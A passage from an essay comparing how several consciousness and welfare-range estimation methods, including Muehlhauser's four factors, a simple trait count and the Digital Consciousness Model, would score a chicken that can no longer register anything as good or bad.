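### Removing the same capacity under each method

Suppose an injury stops our chicken from registering anything as good or bad. None of these researchers has published a figure for such a chicken, so the figures here are new calculations based on their methods.

The injury changes very little on Muehlhauser's four factors. The chicken's ancestry is the same, and a small injury would destroy few of its neurons. The rating for sophisticated behaviour might fall from "low" to "very low". Trout do worse than chickens on the other three factors, and his estimate for them is only ten points lower. If a one-step drop in sophisticated behaviour lowered his estimate by about as much, the chicken would go from 80% to roughly 70%.

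Muehlhauser himself would probably assign a much lower credence, judging by his doubts about Phenumb. The four factors describe what influenced his guesses about normal animals, and they barely measure what the injury affects.

Under Rethink Priorities' definition, if nothing can feel good or bad to the chicken, its best and worst states are equally good, so its welfare range is zero. Simply counting traits gives a higher figure. Suppose there are 90 traits, humans have them all, and a healthy chicken has 45, so its range is 0.50. If the injury removes 15 of the chicken's traits, it still has 30 out of 90, for a range of 0.33. Someone using the method could correct this by setting the probability of sentience to zero, but they would be relying on their understanding of valence rather than on the count.

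In the Digital Consciousness Model, the feature closest to valence registration is "evaluative cognition", the ability to judge things as good or bad. Only one of the 13 perspectives uses it directly. Chickens score at most 0.82 on that perspective. Having the feature multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and lacking it multiplies them by about 0.3, so losing it would reduce a score of 0.82 to 0.17. If all perspectives are weighted equally, this lowers their average by only 0.05, from about 0.47 to 0.42.

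An animal that doesn't care what happens will probably stop pursuing goals, so it might also score lower on the three other perspectives that look for agency or the pursuit of goals. But even if the chicken fell from 0.82 to zero on all four, the overall figure would still be about 0.22.

| Method | What it estimates | Healthy chicken | Without valence registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's four factors | Probability of consciousness of a kind he cares about | 0.80 (published) | About 0.70 |
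| Simple trait count | Intensity of feeling compared with humans | 0.50 (invented) | 0.33 |
| Digital Consciousness Model | Probability of consciousness | 0.47 (published) | About 0.42 |
| Sum over grounds | Credence that the chicken is a patient | 0.95 (invented) | 0.25 |

When valence is missing, the first three methods lower the estimate by about a third or less, but the sum over grounds from the previous section lowers it by nearly three quarters.

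The results differ partly because the methods answer different questions. A chicken that felt nothing good or bad might still consciously see and hear, so it could be right to lower the probability that it is conscious only slightly. The methods also differ in structure. The first three combine many properties, and the injured chicken keeps most of them, including a bird's brain and body. Losing any one property can't bring the total to zero. The sum over grounds gives half of the credence to a view on which only valence matters, so the chicken loses that entire half.

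For the same reason, the list methods distinguish poorly between serious and minor losses. Suppose a second chicken loses 15 traits connected with recognising and ranking other birds, but feels everything it felt before. Its range also falls from 0.50 to 0.33 on the simple trait count. The two losses have similar effects in the Digital Consciousness Model too. Social cognition is as strong a form of evidence on the "person-like" perspective as evaluative cognition is on the perspective concerned with valence, so losing it could also lower the chicken's result by up to about 0.05. The sum over grounds, by contrast, falls to 0.25 for the first chicken and only to 0.85 for the second.

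If experts filled in the model's survey from the injured chicken's behaviour, the loss of valence could look even smaller. One of the indicators is fear, which the survey describes by behaviour such as hiding and avoiding new situations. Experts who didn't know about the injury might well judge that a chicken that still ran from dogs by reflex feels fear.
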